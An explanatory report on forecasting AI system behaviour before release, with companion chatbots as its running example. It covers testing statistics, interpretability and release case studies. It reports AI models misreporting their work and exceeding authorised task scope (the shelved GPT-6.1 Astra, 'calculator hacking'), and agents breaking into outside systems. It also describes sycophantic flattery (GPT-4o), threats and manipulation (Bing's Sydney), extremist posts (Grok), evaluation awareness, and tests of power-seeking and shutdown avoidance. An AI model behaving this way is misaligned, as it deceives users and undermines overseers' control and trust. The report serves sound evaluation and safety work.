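# Knowing what an AI system will do before it is released: the limits of testing and interpretability, and the case of companion products

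## What would it mean to know a system's behaviour before release?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and offer them through chat windows. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare. Developers don't write a model's answers by hand, so they can't look them up in a specification. They therefore test each new model before release, and some also examine its internal computations, to try to predict how it will behave in public use. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test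 from real use.

How good the forecasts are depends on what a developer is trying to forecast, and "the model's behaviour" can mean different things.

### The model and the system

The model is the trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers. Users interact with a system, which consists of the model, a system prompt, an interface, usually some filters, and often a memory.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the conversation. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing such prompts, calls them the main way developers turn a general-purpose model into a particular product. Users normally cannot see the prompt, which applies to all their conversations. According to the paper, a model trained to serve users can still work against them if the system prompt ranks engagement above accuracy.

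Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how much the prompt matters. They held the users' requests fixed, some safe and some unsafe, and changed only the system prompt, across 13 models. They then separated two quantities that a simple refusal rate mixes together. Discriminability is how well a model's refusals track the difference between unsafe and safe requests. The criterion is how ready the model is to refuse anything at all. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones, then

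discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a lower c means more refusals. Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average c of 0.302, prompts that stressed answering gave 0.553, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. Discriminability moved much less. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, the formulas turn that change of prompt into refusing about 82% of unsafe requests where it would have refused 74%, and about 7% of safe ones where it would have refused 4%. The network and the questions are identical in both cases. (The three newest commercial models in the study answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly on the ten open ones.)

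Memory changes the system in the same way, because the network receives memories as additional input. For example, in a prompt template from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for the safety risks of stored memories, software pastes notes from past interactions above the user's new request, with an instruction to use them. Once a company turns on a memory feature like this, every returning user supplies input that no tester wrote.

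Filters can prevent a test from measuring the model at all. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect score of 1.00, entirely because moderation software blocked the test prompts before they reached the model. Among the models that the benchmark could score on their own behaviour, the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 0.89 and the worst, Mistral Large, got 0.17. The perfect scores are valid for the two systems with their filters, but they don't show what either model would write for a company that accessed it without those filters.

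So a test result applies to the particular combination of parts that was tested. If the developer changes the prompt, adds a memory or swaps the filter, the old result becomes evidence about a similar system rather than the product itself.

### Behaviour as a set of probabilities

An AI system can give different answers to the same message even when the system itself has not changed. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, points out that even developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer. In principle, though, they could know the probability of each kind of answer in each context.

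Two of these probabilities matter throughout this report. The elicitation probability is the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour in question. Prevalence is the share of responses or conversations in real use that show the behaviour. It equals the average elicitation probability across queries, with each query weighted by how often users send it.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes encourages people to stop taking prescribed medicine. One conversation in a thousand includes a question about stopping, and the question has an elicitation probability of 1%, meaning that the chatbot encourages stopping 1% of the time when asked. The prevalence of the behaviour is then one conversation in 100,000. Even a tester who thinks of the right question and asks it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a news story makes the question ten times as common, prevalence also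 rises tenfold, even though the network hasn't changed.

### Companion products

A companion product is a chatbot that a company sells, or that people use, for an ongoing personal relationship. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, describes it as built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship, whereas a general assistant answers a question and the session ends. The character a model plays is its persona, which can come from training, the system prompt or the conversation itself.

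The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* distinguishes personality, meaning human-like traits such as warmth or humour, from personalization, meaning adaptation to one user's history and preferences. Companion products tend to have a lot of both, so the system can differ a good deal from one user to the next. On many of them, users also write the characters. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) reports that Character.AI, the best-known platform, had over 20 million monthly users, who had created 18 million chatbots.

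The number of people who use companion products depends on what counts as use. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. Among all adults, 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, 4% used them for companionship, and 3% used Character.ai. The shares were higher among people aged 18 to 29, at 20% for emotional support and 7% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

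These survey answers cover any chatbot, and most emotional use seems to happen on general-purpose ones. JCOTS cites a 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of the people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. A rule or test that applies only to "companion apps" would therefore miss much of this use.

Dedicated companion apps still have large audiences. The *International AI Safety Report* puts their users in the tens of millions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a scan of 110 platforms, estimated 1.1 to 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, though one person may make many visits. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates, according to DatingNews, that Americans spent about 705 million hours (nearly 8 million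 a day) on companion apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from 580 million hours in the same quarter a year earlier.

An invented companion app called Parlour, with round numbers, makes the arithmetic easier. Its maker rents a model from a large developer and adds its own system prompt. Users write their own characters, the app keeps a memory of past chats, and a filter checks the replies. Parlour carries a million conversations a day. At a rate of one conversation in 100,000, the bad advice about medicine would appear in ten conversations a day, or about 3,650 a year.

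### Five claims a developer might make

Parlour's maker is about to switch to a newer model. The company could make several different claims about the medication fault, and evidence that would justify one may barely support another.

The weakest claim is that the fault can occur. One transcript showing the fault proves this, if it comes from the system as it will be released. The transcript doesn't show how often the fault occurs, and unless the search was wide, failing to find one is only weak evidence that the fault can't occur.

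A forecast of direction is a prediction that the fault will become more or less common than it is now. To make one, the maker needs to run the old and new systems on the same inputs, drawn from something like real use, and count how often each system shows the fault. A grader, which is a second model instructed to label whether a response shows the fault, usually does the counting. Graders make mistakes, but the comparison can still be correct. If the grader misses half of the bad responses from each system, the system that produces more of them will still tend to have the higher count. The counts must be large enough that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the difference.

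A forecast of rate, such as one conversation in 100,000, lacks that protection. If the grader misses half of the cases, the estimate is wrong by a factor of two. The test inputs must also occur in the same proportions as in real use, and the test system must match the released one in all the parts described above. Such a forecast is attractive because anyone with access to the traffic can check it after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) scores the company's own forecasts for direction and for rate separately, and treats an accurate rate as the highest standard. It also scores coverage, which here means whether the list of faults was complete to begin with. The forecasts discussed so far depend heavily on coverage, because nobody can estimate the rate of a fault that nobody has thought of.

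No finite number of clean tests can establish that a fault will never occur in a system that chooses its answers at random. That would take an argument that covers every possible input, or a hard limit outside the model. For example, an app with no means of sending pictures will not send a harmful one. Tests can put an upper limit on the fault's rate, but that limit may be less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI says that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At Parlour, a fault at exactly that rate would appear five times a day if each conversation held a single reply, and a hundred times a day if each held twenty.

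Most users and parents presumably care about the claim that people will be no worse off. No collection of transcripts can settle this claim, because it is about what happens to people. Each reply could pass the grader while a user slowly gives up seeing friends. Testing the claim would require following users over time and comparing them with similar people who lack the product or still have the old version, ideally with the groups assigned at random. JCOTS lists the problems with most existing studies: small or unrepresentative samples, short durations, products that change during the research, and many other influences on the same outcome. It also describes a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, in which depression and anxiety had improved after two months but the benefit was negligible after three. A developer who stopped that study at two months would have released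 the product without knowing that the benefit was short-lived.

### The usual checks

Developers mostly rely on four kinds of check before release.

- Fixed test sets, or benchmarks, are lists of prompts with a scoring rule, which developers run on one model after another. They are cheap and make models comparable, but their authors often pick the prompts for difficulty or severity, so a failure rate on the set is not a prevalence.
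- In red teaming, people or other models try to provoke a fault on purpose. A success proves that the fault can occur. For companions, the Future of Privacy Forum also suggests using it to find out which design features lead users to see human qualities in the software.
- Expert use means that specialists, for instance psychologists, talk to the system freely and judge what they get. They may notice a problem that was on nobody's list, though a handful of people can only have so many conversations.
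- In a small trial, a limited share of users gets the new version early and the company compares them with everybody else. Of the four, this comes closest to observing real use, but it tends to be short and it depends on what the company decides to measure. (OpenAI's 2025 update of GPT-4o, which the company withdrew for flattering users, had been through a trial of this sort.)

Only the last of these gives much evidence about whether users end up worse off, and only if the trial runs long enough and someone asks the users about their lives.

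### Looking inside the network

All of these checks examine only the text a model produces. Interpretability is the attempt to explain or predict behaviour from what happens inside the model. Its basic vocabulary is small, and an example from Karny and colleagues covers most of it.

While a network processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they have found that many traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. Karny and colleagues looked for the direction of empathy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. With the help of another model, they wrote pairs of opposing system prompts, one asking for compassion and deep understanding and the other for detachment and facts only. Under each prompt, the model answered questions about 40 situations, such as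 how to support a close friend who has just lost a job, giving 400 responses per trait. A grader scored each response for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept the responses to compassionate prompts that scored above 50 and the responses to detached prompts that scored below 50. To find the direction, they averaged the activations of each group and subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one.

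The result is an arrow, called a persona vector, that points from cold to warm. Calculating how far the activations for a new text lie along this arrow gives a number for empathy without anyone having to grade a reply.

A probe does a similar job. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, in this case "empathetic" and "not empathetic", until it can label new cases. Karny and colleagues preferred the arrow because it needs less data and no training.

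Steering uses a direction to change behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing. If the direction influences empathy, adding it makes the replies warmer and subtracting it makes them colder. This is a stronger test than reading off a number, since a direction might accompany a trait without affecting it. But activations exist only for texts the network has processed, so Parlour's maker would still have to guess what its users will type.

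## What has release revealed that testing missed?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update had already gone through fixed test sets, hands-on use by experts and a small trial. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the model's sycophancy got past all three. Outsiders can't check most of the company's account, but it is more believable because much of what it admits is unflattering.

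### The GPT-4o update

The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, none of which OpenAI had intended.

The likely cause is how OpenAI trains these models. It starts with a base model that has learned to continue text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal may measure whether answers are correct, another whether they are safe, and another whether users like them. The weights OpenAI gives these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

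The April update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

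Changes that are harmless separately can do this together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 30% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.68 to 0.62. A change that raises the share to 35% leaves it ahead, by 0.66 to 0.64. Two such changes together raise the share to 40%, which puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to favor flattery. A developer who tested each change separately would have missed this reversal.

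OpenAI also evaluated the combined model. Results generally looked good on its fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Users in the trial seemed to like the new version.

The trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it judged such trials by the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely get good ratings, so OpenAI could not tell from the good result whether the model was a better assistant or just a more flattering one.

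The warning came from expert testers, whose sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against favourable numbers and launched the model, a decision it has since called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours more. Detection therefore took roughly three days and the complete repair about five. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,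 OpenAI's first and shorter statement, 500 million people used the product each week.

### Measurement and judgement

Two things went wrong before the launch, and they call for different remedies.

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. Researchers at the company were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. In the terms used for OpenAI's later forecasts, coverage failed at a late stage, because staff had identified the problem but OpenAI did not measure it.

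OpenAI's mistake was to give the available numbers more weight than its testers' concerns. How bad a mistake this was depends on how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. If they feel uneasy before every launch, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. Still, the company could have held the update for a week, asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, and built a rough test from those. The delay would have done little harm, since this was a routine update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle.

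The release rules made the wrong choice easier. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI had used its tests for faults such as deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) more to track progress than to decide on releases. It also had no established way to stop a launch because of a tester's impression.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, improve its test sets and trials, and sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the trial looked good. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

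In its first statement, OpenAI also made two promises that matter for companions. It would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because it had concluded that it focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It would also let users choose among several default personalities and adjust the model's behaviour more easily. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses the cause of the fault. More choice may well please users, but every additional personality is another version of the system to test.

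The way people used ChatGPT also changed. OpenAI acknowledged that people had come to use it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery is more dangerous in such advice, since a flattering answer about stopping medication can put someone in hospital, while one about a spreadsheet wastes some time. A set of tests that represented real use reasonably well in 2024 could therefore have become unrepresentative by 2025, even if the tests themselves stayed the same.

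### Bing and the long conversation

Two years earlier, Microsoft had run into a different problem with a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft opened a preview on 7 February 2023, and within about a week, people who had long conversations with the chatbot were publishing transcripts in which it insulted or threatened them. Kevin Roose, a reporter at the *New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours. It called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. It told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

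In a blog post on 15 February, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not designed. Microsoft had built the product for search and wrote that it had not fully envisioned people using it for social entertainment. Two days later it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. It said only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 messages or more.

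Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. This seems too strong, since Roose found the behaviour in a single evening, and testers can also hold two-hour conversations if someone decides it is worth their time. It would have been much harder for them to predict how many users would talk for that long.

Copying the real mix of traffic in a test is not always enough. If 1% of conversations are very long, a sample of 200 would contain about two of them. To learn about these conversations, a tester has to include far more than their natural share, then reweight the results to estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. The behaviour was an early public example of persona drift, in which a model moves away from its intended persona during a conversation.

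Microsoft's five-turn limit was a reasonable emergency measure for a search engine, where most people want an answer and then leave. Parlour, the invented companion app, could hardly adopt the same limit, because it would remove most of what its users came for.

### Grok and the changed instructions

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the model and said the problem was independent of the language model.

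According to xAI, this code had been supplying Grok with outdated instructions for 16 hours. The instructions described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and called for engaging replies that reflected the tone of the user's post. When that post was extremist, Grok's reply tended to be extremist too.

If xAI's explanation is right, no test of the network alone would have revealed this behaviour. xAI reported that it later identified the offending lines in the new instructions by running experiments with them, so the behaviour was reproducible. The same experiments, run a week earlier on a few hundred hostile posts, would probably have exposed it.

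The instructions are also a warning for companion makers. "Match the user's tone" and "be engaging" are ordinary instructions for a friendly character, and neither mentions politics, but their effect depended on who was talking to Grok.

### A release that tests did stop

Internal tests sometimes catch problems before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that testers had authorised, without checking back with them.

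According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. These improvements may be connected to the model's faults. An assistant that pushes through obstacles finishes more work, but some obstacles are limits that the user meant to set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within permitted scope.

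Unlike at the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI now had tests for the faults in question and let a bad result on behaviour outweigh a gain in capability. It had promised to do this in 2025, although it was also under much more pressure by then, because its agents had broken into outside systems during testing that summer. The faults were probably also easier to measure. Testers can compare an AI agent's report of its work on a computer with a log of its actions, but they have no similar record of whether a sympathetic reply about someone's marriage was good for that person.

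Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the same base model for later versions and planned to investigate the root cause, then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI still sold a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and kept its prices for the next version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

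The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

It is less clear how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the shelved GPT-6.1, because OpenAI's summary of its test results compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model released to the public. The blogger thezvi quotes the summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two Astra models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developer and users intend), but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This fault is at least very similar to one that contributed to the shelving of GPT-6.1,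 so OpenAI evidently did not require a model to be free of it before release.

The new model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, the ability or tendency to recognise a test. thezvi argues that similar scores should therefore be treated as a decline, because the tests have become more misleading. That seems a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how differently the model behaves outside tests.

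GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled before release, so nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use. It might have caused serious trouble, or its faults might have been rarer with real customers than in tests designed to provoke them. A mistaken cancellation therefore produces almost no evidence of the mistake, unlike a mistaken launch, which eventually does.

### Why the public cases give no miss rate

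Three well-known misses and one catch don't show that testing usually fails, because misses are more likely to become public. Millions of people can see a fault in a released product, but the public usually doesn't hear about a fault that testers find and engineers fix before release.

The miss rate of testing is the share of faults that testing missed. Suppose Parlour's users discover four serious faults in a year. If the company's testers had caught one other fault before release, they missed four out of five, or 80%. If they had caught 96 others, they missed 4%. The press would report the same four faults in either case, so its coverage isn't enough to calculate the miss rate.

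Even large interventions rarely become public. When OpenAI paused some of its work on the original Astra model in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Those concerns were about what the model could do in an attack, rather than how it treats its users. The problems that companies announce catching are probably not typical, because a developer gains some credit by showing that it can hold back a model, particularly while calling for the whole industry to slow down, as OpenAI was in September.

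A miss rate calculated from either the public list of faults or the company's own can also be too low, because some faults get through testing and nobody notices them. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it within a weekend. A companion that slowly isolated its users might never cause a sudden rise in complaints, and the fault would then appear on neither list.

The public cases are more useful as evidence of how testing fails.

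### The misses by cause

The three misses fall under four causes, and GPT-4o falls under more than one.

| Cause | Case | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| No test for the fault | GPT-4o, April 2025 | A sycophancy test that could block the launch |
| Unrepresentative conditions | Bing, February 2023; in part, GPT-4o's trial | Many long conversations; measures that look beyond immediate approval |
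| A change after testing | Grok, July 2025 | A fresh test whenever the instructions change |
| A warning overruled | GPT-4o, April 2025 | A rule, agreed beforehand, for what happens when testers object |

Better forecasting methods would help mainly with the first two causes, because a developer can add a test once it has thought of the fault, and can make test conversations more like real ones. The first cause is still the harder one, because there are some faults that nobody thinks to test for. One later example at OpenAI was "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search.

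The other two causes are mostly organisational. xAI needed to rerun a test, and OpenAI needed to take its own staff's warning more seriously. A more accurate forecast of the old Grok's behaviour would not have solved xAI's problem, because the system had since changed. A better test might have made the warning at OpenAI harder to dismiss, but someone would still have had to decide that a bad result outweighed the model's popularity in a trial.

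For companion products, changes after testing may be the most troublesome of the four. The change at xAI was an accident that lasted 16 hours, whereas at Parlour users' characters and stored memories keep changing the model's input as a normal part of how the product works. Parlour can retest when it changes its own system prompt, but it can't run a full set of tests each time a user edits a character.

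## How many tests does it take to rule out a rare failure?

Suppose Parlour's system stays unchanged long enough for one large round of tests, and none of them shows the failure. The company can then calculate how common the failure might still be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the true share of conversations in which the failure occurs. One test comes back clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be very surprising. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

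(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If Parlour runs 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that still allows about 300 failures a day. To get the bound below one failure a day, the company needs about 3 million clean tests, or three days of traffic. To get below one a year, it needs about 1.1 billion. One failure during the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

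The 300 a day is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But 10,000 tests would miss the medication fault described earlier, which appears in ten conversations a day, about 90% of the time. Parlour would need around 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### What the rule takes for granted

The bound depends on the assumptions that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Real test programmes tend to violate all three to some degree.

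Suppose Parlour's 10,000 tests are really 100 scenarios, each run 100 times. If the failure depends mostly on the scenario, the repeats add little. In the extreme case, where a scenario either always fails or never does, the company has only 100 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, or 30,000 conversations a day. Twenty replies within one conversation aren't independent tests either, because each reply depends on the ones before it.

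Unrepresentative tests can be a bigger problem. If 1% of a chatbot's million daily conversations are very long and the tests include none that long, clean results don't limit the failure rate in those conversations. The chatbot could fail in all 10,000 of them every day.

A tester can also rule out rarer failures by deliberately testing a situation more often than it occurs in real use, as with Bing's long conversations. If 10,000 tests all ask Parlour's question about stopping medicine and produce no failures, the upper bound on its elicitation probability is 3 in 10,000. Only 1,000 conversations a day include the question, so the bound is 0.3 failures a day, a thousandth of what 10,000 ordinary tests would give. This works only for failures that the question causes, and the tests have to ask it in the many ways that users do.

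The wording of a request can greatly change how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open model, would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries, but 19% of the time for the worst rewording of that question.

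A grader that misses failures weakens the bound. If it catches only half of them, 10,000 clean tests are consistent with up to 600 failures a day. If it can't recognise the failure at all, clean tests set no upper limit. False alarms add work, because a grader that wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand would raise about 3,000 flags in 3 million tests, and someone would have to read them all before calling the run clean.

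### Forecasting the worst query

A pass-or-fail test also doesn't measure how likely a query is to fail. A query that fails once in a hundred tries and one that fails once in a trillion will usually both pass, although the first is far more dangerous. Angell and colleagues compared single answers with repeated sampling by giving 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

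*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this hidden information to forecast failures. It estimates how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then extrapolates from the closest ones to a much larger number of queries. The method has four steps.

1. Draw m queries from the same source as real use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
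2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, and it spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all sit close to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the top score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would reach, where n is the number of queries after release. Setting S = 1/n gives

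ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and converting back gives the forecast for the worst query:

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The published formula for ψ(n) has the wrong sign on b. This version follows from the line before it in the paper.)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. It shows that the largest values from many different distributions tend toward one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel with an analogy to how models improve with training, so the accuracy of the forecasts is a better argument for it.

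Suppose, with invented numbers, that Parlour tests 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. With natural logarithms, a is then about −8.0 and b about −22.4. For a million queries, ψ = −(13.8 − 22.4)/(−8.0) ≈ −1.07, so p ≈ 5.4%.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
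|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Fitted to tests |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Fitted to tests |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

If Parlour had sampled one answer to each of its 1,000 queries, it would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet the forecast is that, on the first day, some user will send a message with about a 1 in 18 chance of producing the failure.

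The worst query is only part of the problem, since many less dangerous queries can add up. In this example, the riskiest 1% of a day's queries would together produce about five failures, and the single worst query would contribute only 0.05 of them. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

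They found that it can be high even when no individual query is likely to fail. Their third forecast is how many queries will exceed a chosen threshold, such as a 50% chance of failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned misuse. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each query, they calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with a particular sentence containing harmful information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

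Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A few forecasts must therefore have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasting too low is the worse mistake in a safety test, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

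For aggregate risk, the researchers went up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for forecasts using the bell curve.

They also tested misaligned actions, which are closer to ordinary use because nobody is attacking the model. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, then gave each assistant multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that the forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the full paper reports errors of 0.14 for the forecasts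 and 0.18 for the simpler method, a much smaller advantage.

These results cover forecasts for at most about three orders of magnitude more queries than the test set. For Parlour, that is enough to go from 1,000 queries to one day of traffic. A year of traffic is 365 million conversations, more than five orders of magnitude above 1,000, and no experiment in the paper checks a forecast that large. The forecast is also sensitive to the ten scores used to make it. If the line in the invented example had passed through 0.2% instead of 0.1% at one query in 1,000, the forecast for a million queries would have been 15% instead of 5.4%.

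Estimating the elicitation probabilities can also require many samples. Parlour would need about 100,000 answers to see ten failures from a query that fails 0.01% of the time. Testing 1,000 such queries would take 100 million answers, far more than the 3 million clean tests the method was meant to avoid. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by checking for one exact sentence, whose probability they could calculate directly. But a companion can encourage someone to stop taking medicine in countless different sentences. In a smaller experiment, the researchers did sample answers and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts were still good, typically within a factor of 1.5, though the probabilities involved were much larger.

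### When the tail bends

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines why these forecasts go wrong. The method assumes that the tail stays straight out to the number of queries expected after release, and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will be most dangerous.

They divide the forecast's error into three parts. Noise in the few top scores pushes the forecast too high on average. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. Rare kinds of query missing from the test set push it too low. Suppose one Parlour conversation in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A day of real traffic contains about 100 of these, but a test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of including none. The fitted line would then describe only the safer conversations.

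Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 63.

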